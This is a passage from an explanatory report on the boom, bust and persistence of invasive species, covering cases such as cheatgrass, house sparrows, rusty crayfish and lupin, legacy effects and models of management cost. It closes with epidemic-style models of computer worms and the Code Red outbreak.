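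Cheatgrass also persists without fire. Of the land that it dominated in the early 1990s and that did not burn afterwards, more than 91 per cent was still dominated by annuals in 2016–2020, compared with about 97 per cent of the land that burned at least once. However, the fire maps begin in 1984, so earlier fires may have started some of these invasions. Among newer conversions, 62.5 per cent of those that did not burn reversed at least once, compared with 41.4 per cent of those that burned. The fire cycle therefore probably speeds the invasion and makes it harder to undo, but cheatgrass would persist without it.

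More than a century after its early spread, cheatgrass shows no sign of a regional bust. Annual grasses dominated about a fifth of the Great Basin's rangeland in 2020, and the area was still growing. In the ungrazed plots of an experiment described in *Prefire grazing by cattle increases postfire resistance to exotic annual grass*, cheatgrass was about as abundant two decades after a fire as it had been one decade after. The researchers say the conversion to annual grassland is likely permanent. Twenty years of data cannot establish that, but a bust as fast as those of some insects and shellfish would have shown up in that time. Cheatgrass has at least one specialised enemy, a midge that parasitises its seeds, but an annual grass can lose most of its seed without becoming rarer.

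### The house sparrow in North America

The house sparrow is a harder test because it has nearly every trait in the table and has still declined. It eats a wide range of foods, and according to *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* it has lived beside people for some 10,000 years. People introduced it to North America in the 1850s, and it colonised much of the continent within forty years. *The Long-Term Fate of Invasive Species* estimates that its population may have reached half a billion.

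House sparrow numbers have since fallen in stages. The Nature Conservancy's *Where Have All the House Sparrows Gone?* (2019) cites a Cornell Lab of Ornithology figure of an 84 per cent decline since 1966. The size of the remaining population is uncertain. *The Long-Term Fate of Invasive Species* puts it at about 25 million birds, while the National Park Service gives about 150 million. Those totals imply falls of 95 and 70 per cent respectively from the peak, though nobody counted the birds at that time.

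The trend is better established than the totals, because observers on the Breeding Bird Survey repeat the same roadside routes. Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *House Sparrow* (2026) reports that the survey's counts in eastern North America fell by 3.8 per cent a year from 1982 to 2007, a total of 62 per cent. The Cornell figure is roughly 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate a population loses about two thirds of its birds in thirty years and takes some 65 years to lose 90 per cent. The decline is large and has lasted for decades, but it would not meet Simberloff and Gibbons's criterion for a collapse.

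The usual explanations for the sparrow's decline include the replacement of horses by cars and tractors, the return of birds of prey, and competition from the house finch. The loss of horses may explain the early decline, since sparrows ate the grain fed to horses, but cars and tractors had replaced most horses by the 1960s and the decline continued. The finch cannot explain the similar decline in Europe, where it does not live. *Drivers of the changing abundance of European birds at two spatial scales* calls the European decline "something of a mystery" and lists changes in farming, predation, shortages of food and nest sites, pollution and avian malaria as possible causes. The sparrow is native to most of Europe, so its decline there need not be related to invasion.

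Living beside people gave the sparrow food across a continent, but it also tied the bird's carrying capacity to farming and building practices that can change just as widely. Its large range may not have protected it much. Berigan (2020) cites European evidence that sparrows move only short distances and so are slow to recolonise places where they have died out. In Levins's model, this means a low colonisation rate (c), so a rise in local losses would empty many patches. The sparrow shows that an invader can be entrenched for generations and still go into a lasting decline.

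### Rabbits under two diseases

Australia's rabbits have persisted despite two introduced viruses, although none of the traits in the table protects against a disease that can spread across an invader's whole range. They recover between epidemics largely because they breed fast.

Suppose that an epidemic kills 90 per cent of a population every fifth year, and that the population can double in each of the other years until it reaches its carrying capacity. From one epidemic to the next, its yearly size would be 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100 per cent of that capacity, an average of 50 per cent. A population that grows by only 10 per cent a year would shrink by about 85 per cent every five years and soon disappear.

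Fast breeding can therefore help an invader persist, but it also makes overshoot more likely, so it should help only species whose food grows back quickly. Rabbits eat mainly grass and other low plants, which regrow after rain.

### Still spreading after two hundred years

Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, studied how long invaders keep spreading after they become established. They combined lists of the birds, mammals and plants found at thousands of sites around the world with the year each non-native species was first recorded in the region, and estimated how long a species takes to reach a typical site.

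| Land | Years until a non-native bird occupies half the sites | Years for a non-native plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland and towns | 75.5 | 85 |
| Plantations and pasture | 168 | about 200 |
| Vegetation regrowing after human use | more than 205 | 134 |
| Natural habitat never heavily altered | more than 205 | about 200 |

The chance of finding a non-native species at a site was still rising 200 years after its introduction, especially for birds and plants and outside cropland and towns. Invaders colonised cropland and towns quickly, which supports the idea that living beside people helps them. A separate analysis, based on the average time since arrival of all the non-native species in a region, found that the rise levelled off after about 150 years except in natural habitat. Liu and colleagues conclude that natural habitats may become less resistant to invasion over time.

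This finding is about occurrence, or whether a species is present at a site. Like the count of countries that tropical soda apple has reached, it does not show how abundant a species is. If a bird spreads from 100 sites with 500 individuals each to 200 sites with 50 each, its occurrence doubles while its numbers fall by 80 per cent. The North American sparrow illustrates the difference. In Ontario the probability of observing one fell by 20 per cent between two atlases, but it was still ubiquitous in the south. In Pennsylvania the decrease was only 2 per cent.

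Local disappearances are also hard to detect in these data, because researchers surveyed each site in only one period. A species that arrived, multiplied and died out before the survey looks the same as one that has not arrived yet. Some of the apparent slowness of colonisation could therefore be due to populations that had already died out.

### Scarce for years, then abundant

Some invaders persist for a long time without being abundant. In September 2009, University of Wisconsin–Madison students on a class trip to Lake Mendota pulled up a net full of spiny water fleas, small crustaceans that eat other drifting animals. The species had never been recorded there. The catch implied a population of billions, so the water fleas seemed to have arrived recently and multiplied immediately.

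The animals' spines survive in sediment, and a core from the lake bed contained them in layers going back at least a decade. Routine sampling had missed the population as many as 200 times. If each round had had a 1.5 per cent chance of catching an animal, the chance of catching none in all 200 rounds would have been about 5 per cent.

The lake is warm, and the species prefers cold water. In a model, a scarce population could not grow at normal summer temperatures but grew rapidly at those of the unusually cold summer of 2009. Without that cold summer, this sleeper population might have stayed scarce indefinitely.

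Cold weather is one of several possible triggers. Spear and colleagues describe fig trees in Florida that could not reproduce until their pollinating wasps arrived decades later. On Santa Cruz Island in California, fennel stayed scarce for more than a century while livestock grazed there, and spread when managers removed the animals. In south-eastern Australia, unusually heavy rain germinated St John's wort seed that a sparse population had left in the soil.

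Even notorious invaders may usually be scarce. Spear and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Hansen and colleagues, which found that most populations of highly invasive aquatic species are small, much like those of native species. The zebra mussel's traits therefore do not determine whether it will be abundant in a particular lake. Some populations of a species become entrenched and others do not, so the table of traits can only suggest which species are likely to have many entrenched populations.

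An invader that collapses without dying out may become a sleeper population, and people may mistake its next outbreak for a new arrival. When Mediterranean fruit fly repeatedly broke out in California, officials assumed that each outbreak came from abroad and tightened controls on shipping. Closer study of where and when the flies appeared indicated that a small resident population had been there all along, which shipping controls could not remove.

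The water fleas in Lake Mendota laid an enormous number of dormant eggs in 2009, and these have kept the population abundant through later summers that were too warm for it. The water fleas could still use up these eggs and become scarce again, depending on future summer temperatures, when the lake's warm and cold layers separate each year, and what eats them.

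## Damage that remains after an invader declines

Some of the harm an invader does can outlast its decline. Ecologists call a change that remains after an invader has declined or disappeared a legacy effect. The four main kinds differ in what it takes to undo them.

| What remains | Example | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|
| An extinction | Feral cats eliminated two native species from Macquarie Island | Nothing can reverse it if the species has gone everywhere. Otherwise, individuals must arrive from elsewhere |
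| Altered soil or sediment | Lupins add nitrogen, and dead mussels leave shells | Enough time for the change to fade |
| A changed community held in place by feedback | Crayfish suppress the fish that would eat their young | A fall in the invader large enough to break the feedback |
| A second invader | Quagga mussels take over from zebra mussels | The decline of the second invader too |

Soil and sediment effects come mostly from ecosystem engineers, species that modify a habitat or its supply of resources. *The ghosts of ecosystem engineers* defines their legacies as changes that outlast the engineer. Mussel shells are one such legacy. In Strayer's shell model, described in the section before last, a bed that gains no new shell loses a fixed proportion of its shell each year. In the hard-water lake, where 5 per cent dissolves a year, half the shell would remain 14 years after the last mussel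 died, and a tenth after 46 years. In the river with faster-moving water, a tenth would remain after 14 months.

An invasive plant's effects can continue after managers clear it. Nsikani et al. (2017) found that the soil effects of *Acacia saligna*, an Australian wattle that has invaded South Africa, can persist for up to ten years after clearing.

### Why a large fall may change nothing

Some ecosystems can persist in either of two states under the same conditions, because feedback maintains each state. Strayer and colleagues cite a reported case involving rusty crayfish and native sunfish in Wisconsin's lakes. Plentiful sunfish keep the crayfish population small by eating the young. In lakes where crayfish are abundant, native fish decline and more young crayfish survive.

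In an ecosystem of this kind, the number of invaders that triggers a change is higher than the number at which the change reverses. This gap is called hysteresis. For example, an ecosystem might shift to an altered state when an invader passes 100 individuals per hectare, but shift back only when the invader drops below 20. If the invader just passes 100 and then declines by 70 per cent, about 30 per hectare remain and the ecosystem stays in the altered state.

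| Year | Invaders per hectare | State of the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Original |
| 2 | 90 | Original |
| 3 | 110 | Altered |
| 4 | 60 | Altered |
| 5 | 30 | Altered |
| 6 | 15 | Original |
| 7 | 30 | Original |

The count is 30 in years 1, 5 and 7, but the ecosystem is in its altered state only in year 5. Even a collapse by Simberloff and Gibbons's criterion may not let the ecosystem recover. An invader that peaks at 300 and falls by 90 per cent is still at 30, and it would have to fall by more than 93 per cent for the ecosystem to return to its original state. Once the ecosystem has recovered, the invader can increase almost to 100 again without doing the same damage.

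A large fall in zebra mussel numbers can also have little effect on a lake's algae, but in that case the amount of algae depends only on how much water the mussels filter now. With hysteresis, the state of the ecosystem depends on past as well as current numbers of invaders.

Slow recovery is harder to distinguish from hysteresis. If the invader stays at 30 for years and the ecosystem gradually returns to its original state, the recovery was only slow. If the ecosystem doesn't change until the invader drops below 20, there was hysteresis. A few years of data will look the same in both cases.

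The fish community in the Florida Everglades had not recovered by 2021 from a boom in invasive African jewelfish, although the jewelfish had declined sharply by 2018 without any control measures. Flood and colleagues used fish counts from two sites in Everglades National Park going back to 1978. Jewelfish invaded the park in 2000 and stayed scarce until 2012, when their density rose 25-fold in a single year. By 2016 they made up between a quarter and a half of the fish biomass. During the boom, the density of eastern mosquitofish dropped by 61 per cent and that of sailfin mollies by 70 per cent. Both species stayed about as scarce, or became scarcer, after the jewelfish declined. The fish community of 2018–2021 was statistically indistinguishable from that of the boom and differed from every earlier period.

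Flood and colleagues' possible explanations for the lasting difference include hysteresis, frequent disturbance, and damage by jewelfish even at low density. An earlier analysis by Pintar and colleagues found that the native fishes it modelled had returned to the densities predicted from water conditions. Some of the lasting difference may therefore come from changes in water rather than from jewelfish, although Flood's group allowed for how long each site had gone without drying out. Four years of data after the bust are not enough to settle the question.

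### Ten lakes in Wisconsin

The record for rusty crayfish in northern Wisconsin is much longer. These crayfish probably declined because they had destroyed the plants that hid them from predators. In *Long-term macrophyte and snail community responses to population declines*, Szydlowski, Elgin and colleagues (2023) compared water plants and snails in ten lakes in 1987, 2002, 2011 and 2020. Swimmers recorded the plants along 25-metre lines at 100 sites and collected snails at 208. Crayfish do little damage to either group when catches are below five males per trap, so the researchers sorted the lakes by that threshold.

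| Lakes | Crayfish, 1987–2020 | Plants in 2020 | Snails in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "low" lakes | Below five per trap in nearly all surveys | Baseline for comparison | Baseline for comparison |
| Three "high" lakes | Above five per trap in nearly all surveys | Far fewer than in the low lakes | Far fewer than in the low lakes |
| Two "bust" lakes | Highest in 1987, then declining | Between the low and high lakes | Between the low and high lakes |
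| Two "boom-bust" lakes | Low in 1987, high in 2002 and 2011, low in 2020 | No detectable difference from the low lakes | Between the low and high lakes |

In this study, plants recovered only partially in the bust lakes, although these had the longest time to recover, with 33 years of crayfish decline. Plants reached the level of the low lakes only in the boom-bust lakes, where crayfish had still been abundant in 2011. Flood and colleagues incorrectly summarise the study as showing full recovery after 33 years of decline.

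One explanation Szydlowski and colleagues offer is that crayfish had been abundant for longer in the bust lakes. But each group had only two lakes, and the bust lakes have no record from before the crayfish arrived, so they may never have had as many plants. With so few lakes, a real difference from the low lakes could also have gone undetected.

In Plum Lake, one of the two boom-bust lakes, wild celery and slender naiad were the two most abundant plants in both 1987 and 2020. In Little John Lake, the other one, northern watermilfoil was the fourth most common plant in 1987, but nobody found any in 2020.

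Even so, the plants did better than earlier work had predicted. In 2014 Baldridge and Lodge reported that invaded lakes had few seeds left in their sediment and suggested that managers might have to restore the plants. Many of the plants in these lakes spread by regrowing from pieces or shoots, which may explain why the shortage of seeds mattered less than expected.

Snails have been slower to recover than plants, although they can move between habitats within a season. Szydlowski and colleagues suggest that snails lag because they depend on plants for a place to live, shelter from fish and the film of algae they eat. If so, snails cannot recover fully until some time after the plants do. Fish that eat snails may also have increased as the crayfish declined, but nobody has measured fish predation in these lakes over time.

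The snails may have recovered less than the comparison between lakes suggests. Snails became scarcer in the low lakes, which had hardly any crayfish, while the other lakes were recovering. This falling baseline makes it easier for an invaded lake to seem to catch up. Part of the decline in the low lakes may be due to survey timing. The 2011 and 2020 surveys took place two to three weeks later in the season than the earlier ones, and many of the snails die after breeding. The researchers counted only live snails, and the share of collected snails that were alive fell from about 75 per cent in 1987 to 43 per cent in 2020.

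### Lupin in Iceland

People have spread the Nootka lupin across Iceland for decades to restore eroded land. *Vegetation succession in areas colonized by the introduced Nootka lupin* (2001), from Iceland's agricultural research institute (RALA), describes a survey of 15 sites where lupin had grown for 10 to 40 years. In the south, plots had 20 to 60 plant species outside the lupin patches and 5 to 25 in the oldest parts of the patches. Losses were heaviest on northern heathland, where most native species disappeared. At some dry northern sites, lupin had little effect on the number of species or increased it.

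About twenty years after the first fieldwork, Magnússon, Magnússon and Sigurðsson (2018), in *Langtímaáhrif alaskalúpínu á gróður og jarðveg á Íslandi*, returned to the same sites. Lupin cover usually peaked 10 to 15 years after the plant arrived. What followed depended on the place:

- At several southern sites, lupin thinned greatly or vanished within 25 to 45 years and left grassland rich in moss and flowers. The researchers' hypothesis is that thick moss and grass stopped new lupins from growing from seed, so the stand disappeared as the old plants died.
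- On northern heathland, which is drier and grows less moss, lupin still had nearly full cover after 30 years.
- On Hrísey, an island off the north coast, cow parsley overran the old lupin stands. The researchers found little else growing there.

Two kinds of legacy combined on Hrísey, where one invader enriched the soil and the richer soil suited the next. At southern sites, nitrogen in the top ten centimetres of soil increased by about 60 kilograms per hectare a year, or roughly 1.8 tonnes over 30 years. RALA's earlier estimate was twice as high. Magnússon and colleagues found no significant increase on northern heaths with richer soil, so added nitrogen cannot explain every change in the vegetation.

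The survey may understate how often cow parsley takes over. The researchers could relocate only 69 of their 93 original plots, partly because cow parsley had spread and partly because of tree planting and the deliberate destruction of lupin.

Whether the southern grassland counts as damage depends on what was there before. On former bare gravel, it adds vegetation, which is why people sowed lupin. On former heath, it differs from the plant community that lupin displaced. *Invasion of a Legume Ecosystem Engineer in a Cold Biome* makes the same distinction in its maps of where lupin could grow, and projects that up to 86.9 per cent of the area now under native vegetation could become suitable for lupin as the climate changes. Other plants may eventually displace the lupin, but the vegetation that follows need not match the original.

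### The 2026 meta-analysis

*Leaving a trace* (2026) is a meta-analysis of legacy effects that pools 648 effect sizes from 46 publications. It is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. Each effect size is a log response ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a measurement made under a legacy to the same measurement without one. A log response ratio of −0.34, for example, means a value about 29 per cent lower. The table converts the averages in *Supporting Information to “Leaving a trace”* into percentages. An asterisk marks averages that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

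| Measurement | Effect sizes | All legacies | Under five years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cover or biomass | 88 | −29% | −20% | −39% |
| Plant performance | 400 | +4% | −1%* | +29% |
| Number of species | 45 | +1%* | −1%* | +4%* |
| Soil nutrients | 82 | +3%* | −8%* | +41% |
| Soil pH | 33 | +4% | +2%* | +7%* |

The loss of plant cover is the clearest result. It appears larger for longer legacies, but the ranges of uncertainty are wide and overlap, at 9 to 30 per cent for shorter legacies and 10 to 58 per cent for longer ones. The data therefore do not show that legacies worsen with time.

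Plants may perform better under long legacies because the soil is richer, but richer soil would not necessarily help native plants. Several of the studies tested native and invasive plants together, and the averages do not separate them. The preprint's tests also showed signs of publication bias in the results for plant performance and nutrients.

Effects vary widely around these averages from one invader to another. In every category, chance accounts for about a tenth or less of the variation among results. One of the 46 studies, by Maclean and colleagues (2018), found that the undergrowth still showed the effects of a rhododendron invasion decades after people had removed the shrubs. Another, by Le Roux and colleagues (2024), found that African olive's effects on Australian legumes through the soil did not persist.

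### Removal and spontaneous decline

Judging by their titles, all 46 studies concern plants. Eleven of the titles mention removing, clearing or eradicating the invader, and none mentions a spontaneous decline. Much less evidence exists on what follows such a decline, and most of it consists of single cases.

| Invader | Period studied after or during the decline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cane toad, Australia | 27 months | Native species did not recover |
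| African jewelfish, Everglades | About 4 years | The fish community still resembled that of the boom |
| New Zealand mud snail, a Californian stream | 10 years | Native grazing invertebrates recovered |
| Reindeer, St Matthew Island | 21 years | Living lichen weighed 8 per cent as much as on an ungrazed island |
| Rusty crayfish, Wisconsin | Up to 33 years | Plants recovered fully in two lakes and partly in two, and snails partly in all four |

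The two shortest studies found the least recovery, so some of the apparent legacies may only be delays. But lichen had barely begun to return after two decades, so short study periods don't explain every case. The toads may not have left a legacy in the strict sense, because even a sparse toad population may go on doing the same harm. The predators they poison were already rare, and a single toad can kill one.

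The effects of removing an invader are an imperfect guide to the effects of its natural decline. Removal can add damage, as Slesak and colleagues (2022) found when removing Scotch broom worsened its effects on soil and plants. It also opens ground quickly, which can favour other invaders. Fuentes-Lillo, García and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Control*, report that after invasive pines were removed from the Patagonian steppe, native plants did not recover and non-native ones increased. A slow natural decline gives neighbouring plants more time to fill the gaps. But an invader that declines because it has used up its food or shelter leaves a badly depleted site, whereas managers can remove an invader before that happens.

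A 2009 review by Jones and Schmitz, which Szydlowski and colleagues cite, found that ecosystems recovered within a decade after people removed invaders. The closest comparison between removal and natural decline comes from a small lake in the same part of Wisconsin, where researchers trapped rusty crayfish for seven years without eradicating them. Water plants recovered substantially, but bottom-dwelling invertebrates did not, perhaps because recovering fish ate them. This broadly matches the lakes where crayfish declined by themselves, though drought may also have caused part of the decline in the trapped lake.

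## Whether managers should wait for a decline

Because damage can outlast an invader, waiting for a decline has a price even when the decline comes. A manager who leaves a harmful invader alone in the hope of a bust is relying on four claims:

- A decline is likely.
- It will come soon enough.
- The harm done in the meantime is reversible.
- Control would cost more than the harm it prevents.

If control is expensive enough, doing nothing can be the right choice even when managers expect no decline, but the reason is then the expense rather than the hope of a bust.

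### The case for waiting and the replies

Strayer and colleagues cite three sources for the view that doing nothing may be the best management: a 2011 article in *The Economist* on boom and bust, a 2014 book by the ecologist Ken Thompson, and Pearce's 2015 book. We can infer little about species that have already multiplied from Pearce's claim about introduced species in general.

A better argument for waiting is that managers can afford to control only some invaders, and money spent on one that would have collapsed anyway is not available for one that would have persisted. Control may also fail or harm native species. This argument works even if most outbreaks persist, as long as managers can tell in advance which ones will collapse.

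The decline of rusty crayfish in Wisconsin suggests that managers can sometimes wait. Crayfish numbers fell only in lakes without many rocks, so a manager might spend the money on the rocky lakes and wait in the others. According to the University of Illinois, Larson thought it was worth finding out whether managers could wait out some invasions. But he did not endorse doing nothing, even for species already in decline, because changes to a lake over half a century are hard to undo. The later survey of ten lakes had more encouraging results, at least for plants.

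Simberloff and Gibbons propose waiting only for species with a record of repeated collapse, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to wait. Strayer and colleagues object to predicting an invader's future from the shape of its population curve. Accumulated enemies may suppress an invader permanently, whereas a weed displaced by taller plants may return after the next disturbance, and the two declines can look alike in population counts. Strayer and colleagues therefore call it "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that a troublesome invader will soon disappear.

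These are good reasons to distrust a forecast of decline, but they do not show that control is worth its cost. That depends on how much control costs and how much damage it would prevent.

### A worked example

Suppose an invader does damage worth 10 a year for ten years, and control costs 60 and ends the damage at once. If the population busts after year 4 and damage falls to 1 a year, waiting costs 4 × 10 + 6 × 1 = 46. If it never busts, waiting costs 100. When the chance of a bust is p, the expected cost is

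cost of waiting = 46p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 54p

If the chance of a bust is 24 per cent, the low estimate for exotic birds, waiting costs about 87, or 27 more than control. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance exceeds about 74 per cent.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Where control can fail, a failed attempt still costs 60, has no benefit, and does not change the chance of a bust.

| Change to the example | Chance of a bust above which waiting is cheaper |
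|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The bust comes after year 1 | 49% |
| The bust comes after year 6 | Waiting always costs more |
| Damage would last 30 years, not ten | Waiting always costs more |
| Control costs 90 | 19% |
| Control has a 20% chance of failing | 46% |
| Control has a 40% chance of failing | Any chance at all |
| The first four years also cause a permanent loss worth 20 | Waiting always costs more |

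The strongest argument for waiting is that control is unreliable. If the chance of a bust is 24 per cent, waiting is cheaper than control when control fails more than about 31 per cent of the time. Larson said that control and eradication often don't work, but he took this as a reason to prevent invasions.

Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. Even when a bust is certain, a permanent loss valued at only 14, less than a year and a half of ordinary damage, makes waiting no cheaper than control. Few people would value the two native species that Macquarie Island lost to cats at so little. But the calculation requires a value, and economists have no straightforward way to price a lost species.

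A manager can also wait, and control the invader only if no bust has come by the end of year 4. In this example, that saves nothing compared with never controlling. Without a bust, the total is 100 either way, because the manager bears 40 in damage and then pays 60 for control that prevents only the remaining six years of damage. Control will cost more if the invader has spread in the meantime.

### How harm changes with numbers

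In the example, a bust that cuts numbers by 90 per cent also cuts damage by 90 per cent, which assumes that harm is proportional to numbers. *Managing the impact of invasive species* (Yokomizo, Possingham and colleagues, 2009) compares four shapes of the density–impact curve, which relates an invader's density to the cost of its damage.

On a low-threshold curve, damage stays near its maximum until the invader is very scarce. For example, even a few wild radish seeds in a grain crop can trigger trade restrictions. On a high-threshold curve, damage is slight until the invader is dense. Paterson's curse, a weed that poisons livestock, does little harm when sparse because the animals avoid it. A straight line and an S-shaped curve fall between these two. On the S-shaped curve, damage rises fastest at intermediate densities.

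One formula produces all four. If x is the invader's density as a share of carrying capacity, damage is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)) − 1/(1 + e^(m/s))

where m sets the density around which damage rises fastest and s sets how gradual the rise is. The table gives the share of the damage that remains when a population at carrying capacity falls by various amounts.

| Curve | m | s | Numbers fall 50% | Numbers fall 80% | Numbers fall 90% |
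|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-threshold | 0 | 0.1 | 99% | 76% | 46% |
| S-shaped | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 4% | 1% |
| Nearly linear | 1 | 1 | 47% | 18% | 9% |
| High-threshold | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

On the low-threshold curve, a collapse that meets Simberloff and Gibbons's 90 per cent criterion still leaves almost half the damage. In the worked example, damage after the bust would be 4.6 a year instead of 1, and waiting would cost 68 even if the bust were certain. On the high-threshold curve, halving the population removes almost all the damage, and declines of that size are far more common than collapses.

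Yokomizo and colleagues used a model of an annual plant or insect to find how much control minimises the sum of damage and control costs, usually over five years. For high-threshold invaders, little control was best at most densities, and managers who wrongly assumed that damage rises linearly with density would waste money on unnecessary control. For low-threshold invaders, maximum effort was best when numbers were low enough to make eradication feasible. Managers who made the same assumption about these invaders would act too late and do too little.

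Yet for some low-threshold invaders the best effort was none. This happened when numbers fluctuated widely, when the population recovered quickly from control, or when the damage was modest compared with the price of control. Partial control can even backfire. The model gives next year's population as

next year's population = λn/(1 + cn)^k

where n is the number that survive to breed, λ is the growth per individual without crowding, and c and k describe how strongly crowding limits growth. Take a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a c of 0.3, as they did, and suppose that control leaves only 100 survivors. If k is 0.8, next year's population is about 620. If k is 1.2, it is about 1,530, half as large again as before anyone intervened, because the survivors breed so well without crowding. For low-threshold invaders with a k above 1, the best effort was zero.

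The model keeps carrying capacity fixed and leaves out dormant seed and spread to new land. Its main lesson, that the shape of the curve matters, does not depend on these simplifications.

Managers seldom know the shape of the curve relating an invader's abundance to its impact. Panetta and Gooden (2017), in *Managing for biodiversity*, explain that nobody can estimate how common impact thresholds are, because many studies of invasive plants do not sample a wide enough range of abundance. They recommend keeping invaders scarce enough to protect the most sensitive native species, which is also cheaper to sustain because control costs rise with abundance. Yokomizo and colleagues warn against delaying action until research has established the curve, especially for low-threshold invaders, for which control is most effective early.

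### What delay has cost

Estimates of the cost of delay from real invasions are large, but they depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. In *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*, Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) modelled the recorded damage from five mammals introduced to Japan. Costs began to surge 40 to 80 years after the first record, and about 90 per cent of the expected long-term damage typically arrived within 10 to 20 years. Accumulated damage by 2050 was projected to range from $0.43 million for the small Indian mongoose to $88 million for the masked palm civet. Ahmed and colleagues call these maximum estimates, because managers may respond to rising damage by doing more than in the past.

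During the decades when an invader causes little damage, waiting seems to cost nothing, and managers can easily mistake the invader for a harmless one. But the model assumes logistic growth, so it projects the mammals' costs if they don't decline and can't show whether they will. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that boom-busts complicate such projections. They also used only cost records, not animal counts, so a different population history combined with a different density–impact curve might fit the same records.

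Several of the same researchers had earlier calculated a "cost of inaction" for *Aedes* mosquitoes, which carry dengue and other viruses. The first recorded damage dates from 1921 and the first recorded spending on control from 1976. They estimated that starting control in 1976 instead of seven years earlier cost $4.57 billion, and that never starting would have cost about $32 billion. Their model assumes that cumulative damage eventually levels off, so annual damage fades to almost nothing even without control. Delay is still expensive in this model because most of the damage occurs before the decline.

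The dates are much less certain than the general point. Almost all the damage figures for the first 73 years, which include the critical seven, came from totals for long periods. The researchers divided these totals among individual years by assuming that damage grew by a constant proportion each year. They also excluded the two largest records of control spending as outliers, which makes control look cheaper.

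*Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) estimates that delays have added about $1.2 trillion to the global cost of invasions, compared with immediate management. A policy of immediate control would not have saved that amount, because records of damage come mostly from invaders that proved costly. A manager who always acts at once must also pay to control some that would have faded or never done much harm.

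### Striking while numbers are low

A decline can also give managers a chance to eradicate the invader. The chance events and Allee effects that wipe out many small founding populations can also eliminate a small remnant, and there are fewer animals or plants to kill. In the model of Yokomizo and colleagues, maximum control effort was best for all four curves when the invader was close to extinction. Moderate fluctuations raised the best effort for low-threshold invaders to the maximum, because a bad year combined with heavy control could eliminate the population. Very large fluctuations lowered the best effort, because good years cancelled the effect of control and bad years made control unnecessary.

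In the worked example, the value of eradicating the invader during the low depends on whether the population would recover. If it would stay low, eradication would prevent only 6 of damage over the last six years. If it would recover after three years and again do damage worth 10 a year, eradication would prevent 33. If the chance of recovery is one in four, as it was for the collapsed exotic birds, eradication would be worth almost 13 on average, about a fifth of what control cost at the peak. It would be worth more if the damage could continue beyond ten years.

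The opportunity to eradicate a population while it is low may be brief. A population that doubles every year can make up a 90 per cent loss in about the time that Aagaard and Lockwood's rule takes to confirm a collapse, so a manager who waits for confirmation may miss the low. Confirmation matters less for eradication than for doing nothing, because eradication also prevents the population from recovering if the bust was temporary.

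The last survivors are hard to find, as with the Argentine ants in New Zealand, and any that are missed can persist as a sleeper population. Eradication also fails if newcomers keep arriving, as lionfish do on reefs that divers have cleared. It is more likely to succeed on isolated islands and in isolated lakes.

### When waiting is defensible

Canadian waterweed is one of the best candidates for waiting. It has collapsed repeatedly, the harm it does by blocking boats is reversible, and cutting it tends to spread it. Even so, a British canal owner in the 1850s might have had to wait a decade or more for a decline, and the weed's record in New Zealand shows that a collapse in one country does not guarantee one in another. The case for waiting is weaker for the giant African snail, because predators released to control it may have caused some of its collapses.

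Waiting is also reasonable when control would itself do serious harm. The rosy wolfsnail, which governments released against the giant African snail, also eats native snails. In Patagonia, non-native plants increased after people removed invasive pines. In such cases, managers can prefer waiting to the harmful method without being confident of a decline, but they should also compare waiting with other methods of control.

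Even a likely decline in the invader is a poor reason to wait when the harm cannot be undone. This applies to native species that live nowhere else, and to ecosystems with hysteresis, which may not recover even after the invader declines sharply.

Waiting for an invader to decline in one place does not justify letting it spread to others. In Wisconsin's muddy lakes, managers could leave the rusty crayfish to decline and still stop anglers from carrying it to other lakes, which may have rocky bottoms where it could persist.

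## Computer worms and botnets from outbreak to persistence

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A botnet is a set of infected computers under common control, which criminals use to send spam or flood websites with traffic. The early growth of these populations follows the same curve as an invasive species, and their declines have taken anywhere from an hour to many years. Researchers have counted some of these populations every hour for years, which almost nobody has done for a plant or an animal.

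### A model with clean-up

In the simplest model of a worm, i is the infected share of all machines, and

di/dt = bi(1 − i) − ci

The spread rate, b, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were vulnerable. The clean-up rate, c, is the share of infected machines that owners clean each day. As in the logistic equation, the factor (1 − i) slows the spread as the infected share, i, rises. The infected share stops changing when b(1 − i) equals c, which gives a steady level of 1 − c/b.

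The table shows a worm with a b of 0.5 that starts on one machine in 10,000.

| Clean-up rate, c | Early doubling time | Time to half the steady level | Steady level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 days | 22 days | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 days | 41 days | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | No growth | | 0% |

In the logistic equation, r is b − c and K is 1 − c/b. Levins's model of habitat patches has the same form. Tripling the clean-up rate only halves the infected share, because cleaned machines can be reinfected.

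Patching, which means installing a fix for the flaw that the worm exploits, takes a machine out of the vulnerable pool. If v is the share of machines without the patch, infected or not, then

di/dt = bi(v − i) − ci

and the steady level is v − c/b. With a b of 0.5 and a c of 0.1, the worm infects 80 per cent of machines when nobody has patched, 40 per cent when 40 per cent have patched, and none once 80 per cent have. The last fifth of owners need do nothing, just as a disease dies out in animals below a threshold density. But v can also rise again, if people connect new machines that lack the patch.

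Both equations assume that any infected machine is equally likely to reach any other. This is fairly accurate for worms that choose internet addresses at random, but the equivalent assumption describes rabbits poorly.

### Outbreaks that peaked within a day

On 19 July 2001 Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web-server software, infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and claffy traced it in *Code-Red* by recording the traffic that arrived at a large block of unused internet addresses, where few legitimate messages go. New infections peaked at over 2,000 a minute. Growth was already slowing when, at midnight, nearly all the copies stopped spreading because the worm's author had programmed it to spread only from the first to the nineteenth of each month.

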